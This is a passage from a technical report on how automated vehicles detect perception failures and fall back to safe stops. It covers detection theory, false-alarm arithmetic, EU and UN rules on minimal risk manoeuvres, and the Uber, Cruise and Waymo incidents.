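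Misses may also cluster, because the bound applies to each failure separately and does not rule out one miss making the next more likely. Luo and colleagues argue that this matters little to an individual driver, who will rarely face two such emergencies, but they concede that the bound is less reassuring for a company with a large fleet. Fog over one city could cause the monitors of a hundred robotaxis to miss failures in the same hour. Luo and colleagues found no strong correlation between misses in the two driving datasets, which is encouraging but is weak evidence about conditions such as fog that affect many cars at once.

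### When novelty detection cannot be learned

A novelty detector trains only on ordinary images, with no recorded failures, and must flag whatever is unlike them. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2022) examines when this is possible in principle. The paper defines novelty detection as learnable if some algorithm, given enough ordinary data, can get arbitrarily close to the performance of the best detector in a given family. The algorithm must do so for every combination of ordinary and unfamiliar images in a specified collection, at a rate fixed in advance for all of them.

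Their first result turns on how much weight α to give to errors on unfamiliar images. For any one detector,

risk = (1 − α) × error on ordinary images + α × error on unfamiliar images

which is a straight line when plotted against α. The training data contain no unfamiliar images, so they hold no information about α, and the algorithm has to choose one detector for all values. That detector can be the best at every α only if it has the lowest achievable error on both kinds of image at once.

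Novelty detection isn't learnable if images from the training classes overlap with images from new classes and the family of detectors includes ones that are perfect on either kind alone. Suppose the training classes don't include electric scooters. From the front, a person standing on a scooter may look exactly like a pedestrian. A detector that accepts such images will miss some scooters, and one that rejects them will flag some pedestrians as novel. So if the collection contains every possible combination of images, novelty detection isn't learnable for any family of detectors worth considering.

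Fang and colleagues then rule out overlap and find that learning can still fail. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The family of detectors has limited complexity, measured by a quantity called the VC dimension.
- For every possible image, at least one detector in the family would flag it.
- There is no limit on how many different images a detector in the family may accept.

Fixed-size neural networks that take continuous inputs generally meet all three. Roughly, a finite training set leaves gaps between its examples, and the unfamiliar images might lie in any of those gaps.

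The positive results are narrower. If ordinary and unfamiliar images do not overlap, standard networks can learn novelty detection when the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. The number of possible digital camera images is finite, but this does not help, because for 1920 by 1080 colour images that number has about 15 million digits. Learning is also possible when the number of ordinary distributions is finite, as when a developer has a fixed set of training datasets. But this requires a single detector that comes close to the lowest error on both ordinary and unfamiliar images, whatever the unfamiliar ones are.

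Detection is also possible, under suitable conditions, when a minimum distance separates unfamiliar images from ordinary ones. This covers the easy benchmarks, such as telling house numbers from animals. For unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, Fang and colleagues leave the question open but suspect that detection is often impossible. A journal version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024), proves impossibility theorems in a theory designed to fit commonly used evaluation measures.

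Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider the existing theory too pessimistic. When they drop the requirement for a single rate of learning that covers every case, several of the negative results become positive. This improves the theory, but it helps a safety engineer less than it might seem, because without a uniform rate the engineer may be unable to say in advance how many training images are enough.

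These theorems undermine the claim that a monitor will flag every unfamiliar input, though none of them shows that a given detector will do badly on a given road. Developers can defend a claim about a monitor only if they specify the kinds of unfamiliar input the claim covers.

### The arithmetic of rare failures

Even a monitor with excellent, proven error rates can be nearly useless if failures are rare enough. Suppose a car has one dangerous failure in 1,000 hours, and its monitor makes one decision a second. It detects 99% of failures and raises a false alarm on only 0.01% of correct decisions, far better than most of the monitors in earlier sections. In 1,000 hours it makes 3.6 million decisions, so

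false alarms = 3,600,000 × 0.0001 = 360

real alarms = 1 × 0.99 = 0.99

A car would have a false alarm about every three hours. It would have about 360 false alarms for each real one, so fewer than 0.3% of alarms would be real. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving ten hours a day would have 3,600 false alarms a day, along with about ten real failures.

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% barely helps, because all 360 false alarms remain. Reducing them to one per real failure would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 3.6 million.

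Whether 360 false alarms for each real one is acceptable depends on what the car does when the alarm sounds. Responding makes sense if it prevents more harm in the one real case than it causes in the 360 others. Easing off the throttle for two seconds is probably justified if the real failure could kill someone, but an emergency stop in the middle lane of a motorway probably isn't, because each stop could cause a crash.

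### Waiting for a second opinion

A persistence filter acts only after several alarms in a row. The causes of false alarms, such as glare or an odd-looking lorry, tend to last, so the last column of the table assumes that each false alarm has a 50% chance of continuing into the next second. If false alarms were independent, the chance of two in successive seconds would be 0.0001², or one in 100 million, and the filter would practically eliminate them.

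| Alarms in a row required | Added delay | Distance covered at 20 m/s | False alarms in 1,000 hours, if independent | False alarms in 1,000 hours, if half continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | 0 m | 360 | 360 |
| 2 | 1 s | 20 m | 0.04 | 180 |
| 3 | 2 s | 40 m | 0.000004 | 90 |

Under the second assumption, each second of delay halves the false alarms. In the dusk example, braking one second later meant hitting the pedestrian at 32 km/h instead of stopping 10 m short. Checking 20 times a second reduces the delay from each extra check to a twentieth of a second, but successive images are then almost identical, so a second check adds less information. The filter also lowers the detection rate, from 99% to 98% with two independent checks, and discards any real failure that flickers. Requiring three alarms in the last five checks, for example, would catch more flickering failures but let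 more false alarms through.

### Uber's one-second wait

Uber used a wait of this kind in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the system, on detecting an emergency, suppressed its planned braking for one second while it verified the hazard and calculated another path, or while the human operator took over. An emergency was any situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s² or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. Uber told investigators that it had added the wait because false alarms might otherwise cause needless extreme manoeuvres.

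The car was doing 45 mph, or 20 m/s, when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead of it in the dark. These are the main events from NTSB's two reports:

| Time before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Radar detected her, and the system classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | Lidar detected her as an unknown object, which the system treated as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
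| 2.6 s | The system classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 s | It classified her as unknown again, now partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | It determined that a collision was imminent, and the one-second wait began |

After the wait, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The system was designed to brake hard at that point only if braking within its limits could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it would sound a warning and slow down gradually, rather than brake hard to reduce the impact speed. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

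Removing the wait alone would have made only a modest difference, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was roughly 22 m away and doing about 19 m/s. Immediate braking at the full 7 m/s² would have cut the impact speed to about 26 km/h, which people often survive. With the limit on how quickly braking could build up, the impact speed would still have been about 55 km/h.

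The system also lost time before the wait began. Each time it reclassified the pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history, including the evidence that she was moving across the road. At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was still about 48 m away and could have stopped in about 42 m, even with the limit on how fast the braking built up. A one-second delay from a filter is much more dangerous when perception has already used up four seconds.

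The operator was the backup during the wait, but she was looking down at her phone. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. A driverless car would have no operator to act as backup during such a wait. The NTSB also criticised Uber for switching off Volvo's automatic emergency braking without fully replacing it, and found that the rule against braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk. Uber later changed the system so that it would brake to reduce the severity of a crash.

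### Tesla's unexpected braking

Tesla's driver-assistance system had the opposite problem. NHTSA opened an inquiry in 2022 after receiving about 300 reports of Model 3 and Model Y cars slowing down for no apparent reason, and closed it on 2 July 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). Tesla had issued software updates in early 2022 to reduce the braking, and reports had fallen to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. NHTSA also found little demonstrated hazard, since the cars stayed in their lanes and the slowing didn't bring following vehicles close enough to cause a collision.

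This is fair evidence that needless braking became rarer and that the braking in these cases was mild enough for following drivers to cope with. The reports can't establish a rate, though, because drivers who have got used to a fault or expect it may stop reporting it. They also don't show whether the updates made the cars slower to brake for real obstacles. On the day it closed this inquiry, NHTSA asked Tesla a similar question about later changes, in its letter about crashes in poor visibility.

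## How graceful degradation is specified

A car's response to an alarm determines whether it can tolerate a false one every few hours. Engineers have to decide on this response in advance, because a car travelling at 20 m/s has no time to work one out after its lidar fails. For each failure, they specify what the car can still do, how fast and where it may drive, and where it should stop. Regulators set some limits but leave most of these decisions to the manufacturer.

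### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

Engineers have long used these three terms loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021) proposed consistent definitions in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*. In simplified form:

- **Fail-operational:** after the fault, the system still performs its function as well as it normally must.
- **Fail-degraded:** the system still performs its function safely, but below its normal performance.
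- **Fail-safe:** the system stops performing its function and enters a state that is safe without it.

Terms such as "fail-operational" and "fail-degraded" apply only to a stated fault or combination of faults. A car with two independent brake circuits may be fail-degraded if it loses one and unsafe if it loses both. A brochure that calls a car "fail-operational" without naming the faults therefore gives the buyer very little information.

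The label also depends on which level of the system it describes. A lidar that switches itself off when it detects an internal fault is fail-safe. If the car then continues at a lower speed using its cameras, the car is fail-degraded.

Removing the driver changes which failures are safe. In the earlier power steering example, a relay cuts power to the steering motor when the current is too high, which is fail-safe in an ordinary car because the driver can still turn the wheel by hand. The same relay would leave a driverless car unable to steer. A driverless car that responds to a fault by stopping is fail-safe as a vehicle, but its brakes have to keep working throughout the stop, which takes about five seconds. Its steering and some of its perception also have to keep working, unless the road ahead is straight and empty. A fail-safe driverless car therefore needs several parts that are fail-operational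 or fail-degraded.

### From abilities to a restricted domain

It is easier to base the car's response on which of the abilities needed for driving it has lost than to write a separate response for every combination of broken components. Twenty components give 20 single failures, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total.

In *Ability and Skill Graphs for System Modeling, Online Monitoring, and Decision Support for Vehicle Guidance Systems*, Reschka, Bagschik and colleagues (2015) describe a graph for organising the specification of graceful degradation. The top of the graph is the whole task, such as driving along a city street. Below it are the abilities the task needs, such as detecting pedestrians, keeping to the lane and braking, which depend on further abilities down to individual sensors and actuators. While the car is driving, monitors rate the lower nodes, and the ratings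 pass upward through the graph.

A simple version needs two rules. When a task needs several abilities together, the weakest one limits it. If either of two components can provide an ability, the better one sets the level of that ability. Suppose lidar reliably detects pedestrians at 80 m by day and night, and the camera does so at 60 m by day and 30 m by night. If the lidar fails, the detection range falls to 60 m by day and 30 m by night.

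The second rule slightly underestimates the effect of a failure, because a backup sensor often serves another purpose. When the lidar fails, the car loses its range measurements and can no longer check whether the lidar and camera agree. A good graph includes monitors, such as this check, among the components that can fail.

In *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) base the driving a car is permitted to do on the abilities it still has. The developer defines the operational design domain (ODD) in advance for a fully working car. The car then maintains a smaller "restricted operational domain" that matches its current condition. If the car is outside this restricted domain, it must either return to it, for example by slowing down, or stop. In the example, a lidar failure at noon might rule out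 only the highest speeds, while the same failure at midnight would also rule out faster roads.

The British vehicle engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) recommends a similar tool from aviation, the minimum equipment list. It sets out which subsystems must be fault-free for the vehicle to operate in a given mode, and a vehicle can have several lists for different degraded modes.

All these methods need the monitor to identify the failed part correctly. In the Apollo experiments, the simple tests did this less well than the factor graph. A functional insufficiency is a bigger problem, because when a camera network misses a person in a dark coat, every node in the graph may still be rated healthy.

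### A worked degradation table

The table is an invented example for a driverless taxi with the detection ranges above and a top speed of 20 m/s (72 km/h), but engineers can derive most of its entries from physics and failure rates.

| Failure | Remaining capability | Permitted driving | Time limit | Stopping place | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of two braking controllers | Full braking, but no spare | Normal route, no new passengers | 10 minutes | Nearest parking space | Repair and brake test |
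| Lidar, by day | Camera detects pedestrians at 60 m | Up to 18 m/s | End of the trip | Depot | Repair and alignment check |
| Lidar, by night | Camera detects pedestrians at 30 m | Up to 12 m/s, slower streets only | 10 minutes | Nearest parking space | Repair and alignment check |
| Map position, with lane lines visible | Can keep to the lane but not identify exits | Current lane only, up to 12 m/s | 30 seconds | Shoulder if clear, otherwise the lane | Two independent position estimates agree for 10 seconds |
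| All forward perception | Brakes, steering and the last known free space | Braking along a stored path | About 5 seconds | In the lane | Repair and inspection |
| Steering | Brakes | Braking only | About 5 seconds | Wherever the car comes to rest | Repair after towing |

The speed limits ensure that the car can stop within the distance it can see, and they come from the maximum-speed formula in *Perception Simplex*. For one second of reaction and braking at 4 m/s², a 60 m view gives √(16 + 480) − 4 = 18.3 m/s, and a 30 m view gives √(16 + 240) − 4 = 12 m/s. Halving the view cuts the speed by only a third, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. A slippery road lowers the limits further:

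| View | Highest speed, braking at 4 m/s² | Highest speed, braking at 2 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 18.3 m/s (66 km/h) | 13.6 m/s (49 km/h) |
| 30 m | 12.0 m/s (43 km/h) | 9.1 m/s (33 km/h) |
| 15 m | 7.7 m/s (28 km/h) | 6.0 m/s (22 km/h) |

These limits assume that the obstacle is stationary and that the sensors detect it at the stated range. They don't protect a pedestrian who steps out from behind a van 10 m away. On a road too narrow for two cars, an oncoming vehicle also covers part of the visible distance, which leaves less room to stop.

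A low speed limit can itself be dangerous, because drivers coming up behind may not expect a taxi doing 43 km/h on a road where others do 100 km/h. The night-time entry therefore restricts which roads the taxi can use as well as its speed.

The car also can't reach its new limit instantly. If the lidar fails at night while the taxi is doing 20 m/s, the taxi travels 20 m during a one-second reaction time, then another 32 m as it brakes at 4 m/s² for two seconds to reach 12 m/s. For those three seconds it is going too fast to stop within the distance it can see. If a pedestrian is standing 30 m ahead when the braking begins, the car will hit them at 46 km/h unless it brakes harder than 4 m/s². No entry in the table can remove this period of excess speed, so the designer would have to fit a second long-range sensor or accept a lower speed at night even when the lidar is working.

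### Time limits and resuming

A time limit keeps the chance of a second failure small. Suppose one braking controller fails every 10,000 hours, and the remaining one fails at a rate of one per million hours. If the car drives for ten more minutes, the rate at which both fail in this way is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶ × (1/6) = 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

or about 0.017 FIT. Driving for another eight hours instead would raise it to 0.8 FIT, a noticeable part of the 10 FIT budget for ASIL D.

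As with the steering relay, the calculation assumes that the two failures are independent. If water in a shared connector caused the first fault, the second may follow within minutes. If this happens in one case in a hundred, the combined rate is 10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶ per hour, or 1,000 FIT, and a ten-minute limit is far too long. A designer who can't rule out a shared cause should have the vehicle stop sooner.

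The condition for resuming should be stricter than the condition for degrading. Otherwise, a dirty camera whose range hovers around 60 m could make the car repeatedly speed up and slow down. A more serious problem appeared in the Apollo experiments, where the alarm stopped while the deer was still in front of the car. Because the end of an alarm is poor evidence that the fault is gone, the car in the table resumes only after a repair or an independent confirmation.

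### Where to stop

SAE's J3016, the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, includes the term "minimal risk condition" (MRC). Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes the MRC as basically where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. SAE's definition includes no criteria for whether a particular stop is acceptable, as *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors based on Environmental and Vehicle Conditions* (2019) points out, even though the name suggests that somebody has compared the risks and picked the lowest.

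After a fault, the car's remaining abilities are the first limit on which manoeuvres it can perform. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the standard ISO 23793-1, classifies minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs) and sets requirements for the two simplest. These are the straight stop, in which the car brakes without steering to follow the lane, and the in-lane stop, in which it follows the lane as it slows. Pulling over is more demanding because the car has to detect what is beside and behind it, find a free shoulder and check that no cyclist is using it. Continuing to a car park requires the car to perform nearly the whole driving task.

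When several stops are possible, the designer can compare their total risk:

risk = crash rate while driving × driving time + crash rate while stopped × time stopped

Suppose a degraded car on a motorway could reach a car park in two minutes. Suppose also that it would crash once in 1,000 hours of degraded driving, that a car stopped in a live lane gets hit once in 500 hours, and that recovery takes 30 minutes. The risk of a collision is then about 1 in 30,000 if the car drives on and 1 in 1,000 if it stops in the lane. Driving on is safer unless the degraded car would crash more than about once in 33 hours.

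That is a very poor standard of driving, so on these numbers a car should keep going after most partial failures. It shouldn't keep going after a complete loss of forward perception, because it would crash within minutes. The hardest cases lie between these two, when the car can't determine how much it can still detect. The calculation also leaves out the severity of each crash and the effect on others, such as an ambulance stuck behind the car. Stops have caused harm in service, so a designer can't treat stopping as free of risk.

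The British standards body BSI's *Minimal risk condition* gives two examples of how a vehicle might respond to a fault. A car with a minor sensor fault on a highway may move to the hard shoulder, slow gently and switch on its hazard lights. A low-speed shuttle in a city with a damaged forward lidar might stop at once, because it has lost more of its perception and a stationary shuttle in slow traffic is in less danger than a stationary car on a highway.

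### Keeping a way out

The best stopping place is no use if the car can't reach it when the fault occurs. A car overtaking a lorry can't pull over to the shoulder until it is past it. Contingency planning deals with this by requiring every plan to leave at least one acceptable alternative available.

Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) apply the idea to perception failures in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*. Model predictive control (MPC) works out the best series of control commands for the next few seconds, carries out the first one and then repeats the calculation. In the fallback-safe version, the controller calculates two plans at each step:

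1. The normal plan uses the perception system's estimates to make progress.
2. The fallback plan reaches a safe state without using the perception system.
3. Both plans must begin with the same command.

The fallback stays available because both plans start with the same command, which makes the car's next action the start of a safe stop. If the monitor raises an alarm, the car carries out the rest of the fallback plan; otherwise, the controller computes two new plans from the new position.

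The fallback must remain safe for any perception error up to a chosen size, since the car's estimate of its own state may be slightly wrong when the plan begins. The monitor must detect any larger error. The researchers set its threshold by conformal prediction, the method that Luo and colleagues used to bound a miss rate. The monitor and controller then share one precisely stated assumption, which improves on designing them separately. The researchers tested the system on a simulated aircraft steering along a taxiway, and they needed orders of magnitude fewer examples to calibrate the monitor than to retrain the perception network. The guarantee holds only if new failures resemble the recorded ones, and a city street contains many more moving objects than a taxiway.

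A fallback that stops the car along a stored path without perception is hard to make safe near pedestrians. At 20 m/s, with half a second's delay and braking at 4 m/s², the car needs 5.5 seconds and 60 m to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers about 8 m in that time, so anyone within 8 m of the path could be on it before the car stops. At 10 m/s the stop takes three seconds and 17.5 m, and the pedestrian covers 4.5 m. To guarantee that no pedestrian could reach the path before the car stops, the planner would have to drive very slowly past an occupied pavement. In practice a designer would probably give the fallback its own simple obstacle detector, which would have to keep working after the failure.

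### What EU law requires

Sections 3 to 5 of Annex II to the European Commission's 2022 regulation set out the EU's fallback rules. They first require the automated driving system (ADS) to recognise conditions including rain, snow, fog, light, lane markings and road type, and to anticipate leaving its operational design domain (ODD). When it reaches the ODD boundary, it must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM).

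Section 4 covers failures. The ADS must diagnose its own faults and judge whether it can still perform the entire driving task. What follows depends on the answer:

- If a fault does not significantly compromise performance, the ADS must "respond safely".
- If a failure prevents it from performing the driving task, it must carry out an MRM.
- If the failure affects braking or steering, the MRM must take account of the performance that remains.

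The taxi that loses its lidar at night falls between the first two cases. Its performance is significantly worse, but it can still drive at 12 m/s. The regulation's definition of a "control strategy" includes temporary performance restrictions among the possible responses to failures, which suggests that a speed limit would be acceptable. The manufacturer still has to decide when a restriction is no longer enough.

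The duty to diagnose faults applies more clearly to malfunctions than to functional insufficiencies. The regulation defines a fault as "an abnormal condition that can cause a failure", and a network that misses a pedestrian while working as designed may have no abnormal condition to diagnose. The regulation covers missed detections and glare elsewhere, under operational safety and critical scenarios, where the ADS is expected to handle them. Read strictly, the self-diagnosis rule could therefore exclude many of the perception monitors described earlier, although the ADS's duty to judge its own ability to drive may cover them.

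Under section 5, the car must stop in the "safest possible place" given the traffic and the road, while aiming to keep its deceleration demand to 4 m/s² or less. The section sets no time limit for reaching that place. The car may leave the minimal risk condition (MRC) only after a self-check, an operator or both confirm that the cause is gone. A self-check alone is enough, so the system that failed may also clear the car to drive again.

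If a car has stopped in a bad place, an operator may ask the ADS to use its remaining performance to reach a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h. At that speed, a car that reacts in one second and brakes at 4 m/s² stops within about 2 m, so even badly degraded perception could be enough.

### The March 2026 amendments

The European Commission's amendments left sections 3 to 5 unchanged and added detailed rules for automated valet parking, with a top speed of 30 km/h. A parking car must go directly to a minimal risk condition (MRC) when it detects damage to itself or misuse. If a positioning error briefly makes it appear to have left its permitted area, it may continue once it confirms that it is still inside. This works like a persistence filter, but the rule sets no maximum duration for the error.

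The amendments also list tests in which an examiner covers a sensor that watches the car's path, cuts a sensor's data connection, interrupts the radio link to the car park or disables a system in the vehicle. The car must detect the failure and react appropriately. The cut connection is easy to detect, because a heartbeat check would catch it within a fraction of a second.

In another test, closer to the example of the dark coat at dusk, the examiner places objects in the car's path that are difficult for its sensors, such as ones with uniform surfaces or little contrast with the background. This tests whether the car copes with its weaknesses, and a monitor is only one way to pass. The approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for all the tests, and the amendments do not specify how many times to repeat them.

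### The UN rules of June 2026

In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two sets of rules for automated driving, UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. The forum belongs to the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), but its members include Japan, China and the United States. According to Inside Global Tech (2026), a law firm's blog, UN Regulation 185 binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, and they recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is a template that other countries, including the United States and China, may turn into national law.

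UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to take effect about a month later, but Regulation 185 cannot enter into force before the end of January 2027. Under the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, countries have six months to object, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do.

The UN rules call the stopped state a "mitigated risk condition", a more modest term than "minimal risk condition". They distinguish features that need a fallback user, a person who must take over when asked, from features that do not, such as those in a driverless taxi. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), a submission from the engineering society behind J3016, objected to draft guidance that would have allowed driverless features a lower standard of stopping. Under SAE's text, both kinds of feature must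 aim for a safe place and obey traffic rules when they stop after leaving their ODD.

The rules specify when a car must fall back but not how. Under guidance proposed in UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the requirements fix neither the process of reaching a mitigated risk condition nor its end state. The car is expected to be fully stopped with the parking brake on, perhaps with its hazard lights flashing. Examples of end states include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot. For the taxi on the motorway, those options differed in risk by a factor of 30.

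UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to amend the draft Global Technical Regulation, sets a deceleration of 4 m/s² in a table that specifies fallback to a mitigated risk condition, which matches the EU's figure. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the forum's working party adopted a revised version in May.

China's own standard is more specific about lane changes. If the fallback user of a Level 3 system fails to take over, the system must be able to change lanes during the MRM, so a car that can only brake in its own lane would not comply. The standard applies to new types of vehicle from July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations.

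### Stops in unsafe places

Manufacturers must report certain events to the authorities after a vehicle goes into service. Under the UN rules, one of these is a failure to achieve a mitigated risk condition when the car needed to. However, a car that stops in the fast lane just beyond a blind bend doesn't count as such a failure, because it has achieved the condition by being stationary.

SAE's *ADS* (2026), another submission from April, identified this gap. The regulatory text does not require a report when the car reaches the condition in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way to a stop. It also does not define an unsafe place.

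The regulators discussed the matter in Brussels in July. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group added an example to the revised guidance of a failure to achieve the condition, in which the car does not reach a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. But the group removed the wording about the chosen stopping place and postponed the question of stops that contribute to a collision before the car has moved away until the next phase.

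A car that stops in the lane when it was supposed to reach the shoulder now has a reportable failure, which has some value. But this measures the car against the manufacturer's own plan. If the safety case allows a stop in the lane after a given fault, the same stop may not count as a failure, however dangerous the lane was. Regulators who want to know how often fallbacks end badly would need another source, such as crash reports, which would omit stops that avoided a crash only by luck.

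The guidance is unfinished. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) schedules a possible vote for March 2027. In September, Canada proposed replacing "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and requiring the ADS to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach one. Britain submitted open questions about how to define the condition and what the car must do afterwards. The group that will consider these questions will first meet in The Hague from 7 December 2026, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

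### The missing detection rate

Every duty to respond to a failure depends on detecting it, but sections 3 to 5 of the EU rules set no maximum miss rate, false alarm rate or detection delay. The UN rules appear to take a similar approach. Japan's representative told the forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service reports than on strict pass/fail tests, according to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

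A single fixed miss rate would not suit every fault, because 1% may be excellent for a fault that occurs once in a million hours and far too high for one that occurs every day. It could also favour one kind of sensor or push manufacturers towards monitors that brake constantly.

A manufacturer can instead work backwards from the overall risk it has chosen to accept. Suppose it adopts the EU's indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour and allows missed perception failures a tenth of that, or 10⁻⁸. If the car has one dangerous perception failure in 1,000 hours, and one missed failure in ten kills someone, then

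miss rate ≤ 10⁻⁸ / (10⁻³ × 0.1) = 10⁻⁴

The monitor may miss no more than one failure in 10,000. If dangerous failures were ten times rarer, it could miss one in 1,000. Section 7 of the same annex requires manufacturers to derive validation targets from their acceptance criteria, but it does not require a target for a monitor's miss rate.

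## What happened when vehicles fell back in service

To fall back safely, a car has to detect that something is wrong, choose a suitable response, carry it out and then stay put until it is safe to move. Robotaxis have failed at each of these steps on public roads. In the best-documented case, the car detected a collision but chose the wrong manoeuvre.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company owned mostly by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on to pull over with her underneath. Cruise (2024) released an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent's timeline runs from the moment the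 taxi hit her:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h, with the taxi in the next lane at 28 km/h |
| −0.78 s | She landed in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead of it |
| −0.25 s | The taxi detected something in its path and began to brake and steer right |
| 0 s | The taxi hit her at 30 km/h |
| 1.78 s | It came to a stop |
| 1.83 s | It moved off again to pull over |
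| 5.8 s | A wheel-speed check triggered an immediate stop |
| 8.8 s | It stopped for good, having dragged her about 6 m at up to 12 km/h |

Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably have hit her too, and that the taxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. The second claim is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures. It calculates that the taxi could have stopped in time if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which gave it 2.1 seconds after the Nissan hit her to make that request. A person surprised at night typically takes two to three seconds to react, but a computer can react much faster. The taxi was tracking both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision, but its planner did not account for what would happen if they collided.

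Cruise's software then chose the wrong fallback. It decided between an emergency stop and pulling over by estimating which side of the car an impact was on, based on where it had been tracking nearby objects just before the impact. By then the woman was lying on the road, with only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane, visible to the lidars. The software placed her beside the car, registered a side impact and chose to pull over.

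Cruise's engineers had designed the software to treat any object that was not a vehicle as if it were a person when choosing a response, so it made no difference that perception had stopped classifying the woman as a pedestrian. They had no equivalent protection against errors in her position.

A map error then made things worse. The taxi had stopped in the outermost lane, where the manoeuvre was supposed to end, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another. This dormant fault did no harm until the car needed somewhere to stop.

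There was plenty of evidence that the car should not move. The anti-lock brakes activated when a front wheel ran over the woman, and a side camera showed her legs the whole time. The perception system briefly detected the legs but never tracked them. A basic hardware check finally stopped the car. The car's left rear wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, and four seconds after the car moved off, the difference had grown enough for the software to treat it as a malfunction. The car then took another three seconds to stop, although braking from 12 km/h at 4 m/s² takes less than one.

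### Degraded states and the decision to move

Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Apart from the map error, this was a functional insufficiency. Cruise's rules for degraded driving covered malfunctions:

| State | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless malfunction | Keep working until the end of the shift |
| 2 | A tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip, under tighter limits if needed, then return for repair |
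| 3 | A malfunction that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over somewhere safe |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually using the backup system and stop away from places such as junctions |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the lane |

These rules are sensible and resemble the invented degradation table for a taxi in the previous section. But the taxi in the crash was in none of these states just beforehand, and it entered one only when the wheel-speed check raised an alarm.

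A car that can't detect where it has been hit should stay where it is. In the earlier motorway example, stopping in a live lane for half an hour carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of a collision. If that collision would be as harmful as dragging someone, the car should pull over only if it estimates the chance that someone is underneath at less than 1 in 1,000. The speed limit on this street was 25 mph (40 km/h), so stopping in the lane was probably safer than on a motorway, and the chance of someone being underneath would have needed to be even lower to justify pulling over.

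Cruise recalled 950 driving systems to update their collision detection software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*. NHTSA records that the update went first to Cruise's supervised test cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had already suspended the company's driverless permit on 24 October. Koopman (2024), a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs and the company then cut 24% of its workforce.

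### Moving off too soon

Some Waymo cars have also stopped correctly but then moved too soon. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes cars that stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing, then set off again before the bus turned off the lights or folded away its stop arm. Waymo had updated the software on all affected cars before filing the report in December 2025.

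In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole fleet. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars failed to stay stopped for the hand signals of police directing traffic at junctions. Waymo had again fixed the problem before filing the recall.

Deciding when to move off is harder at a hand-directed junction than behind a school bus, which shows a clear signal until it is safe to pass. An officer may hold up a hand, then turn to face other traffic for ten seconds while the light above stays green. A car that waits for an explicit wave will obey the officer, but could wait forever if the officer leaves. The designer therefore needs a second way to end the stop, such as asking a remote staff member to check the camera images.

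### Slowing down for a flood

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo taxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo says that because of the defect, its cars may slow but not stop for such water on faster roads, which can lead to loss of control.

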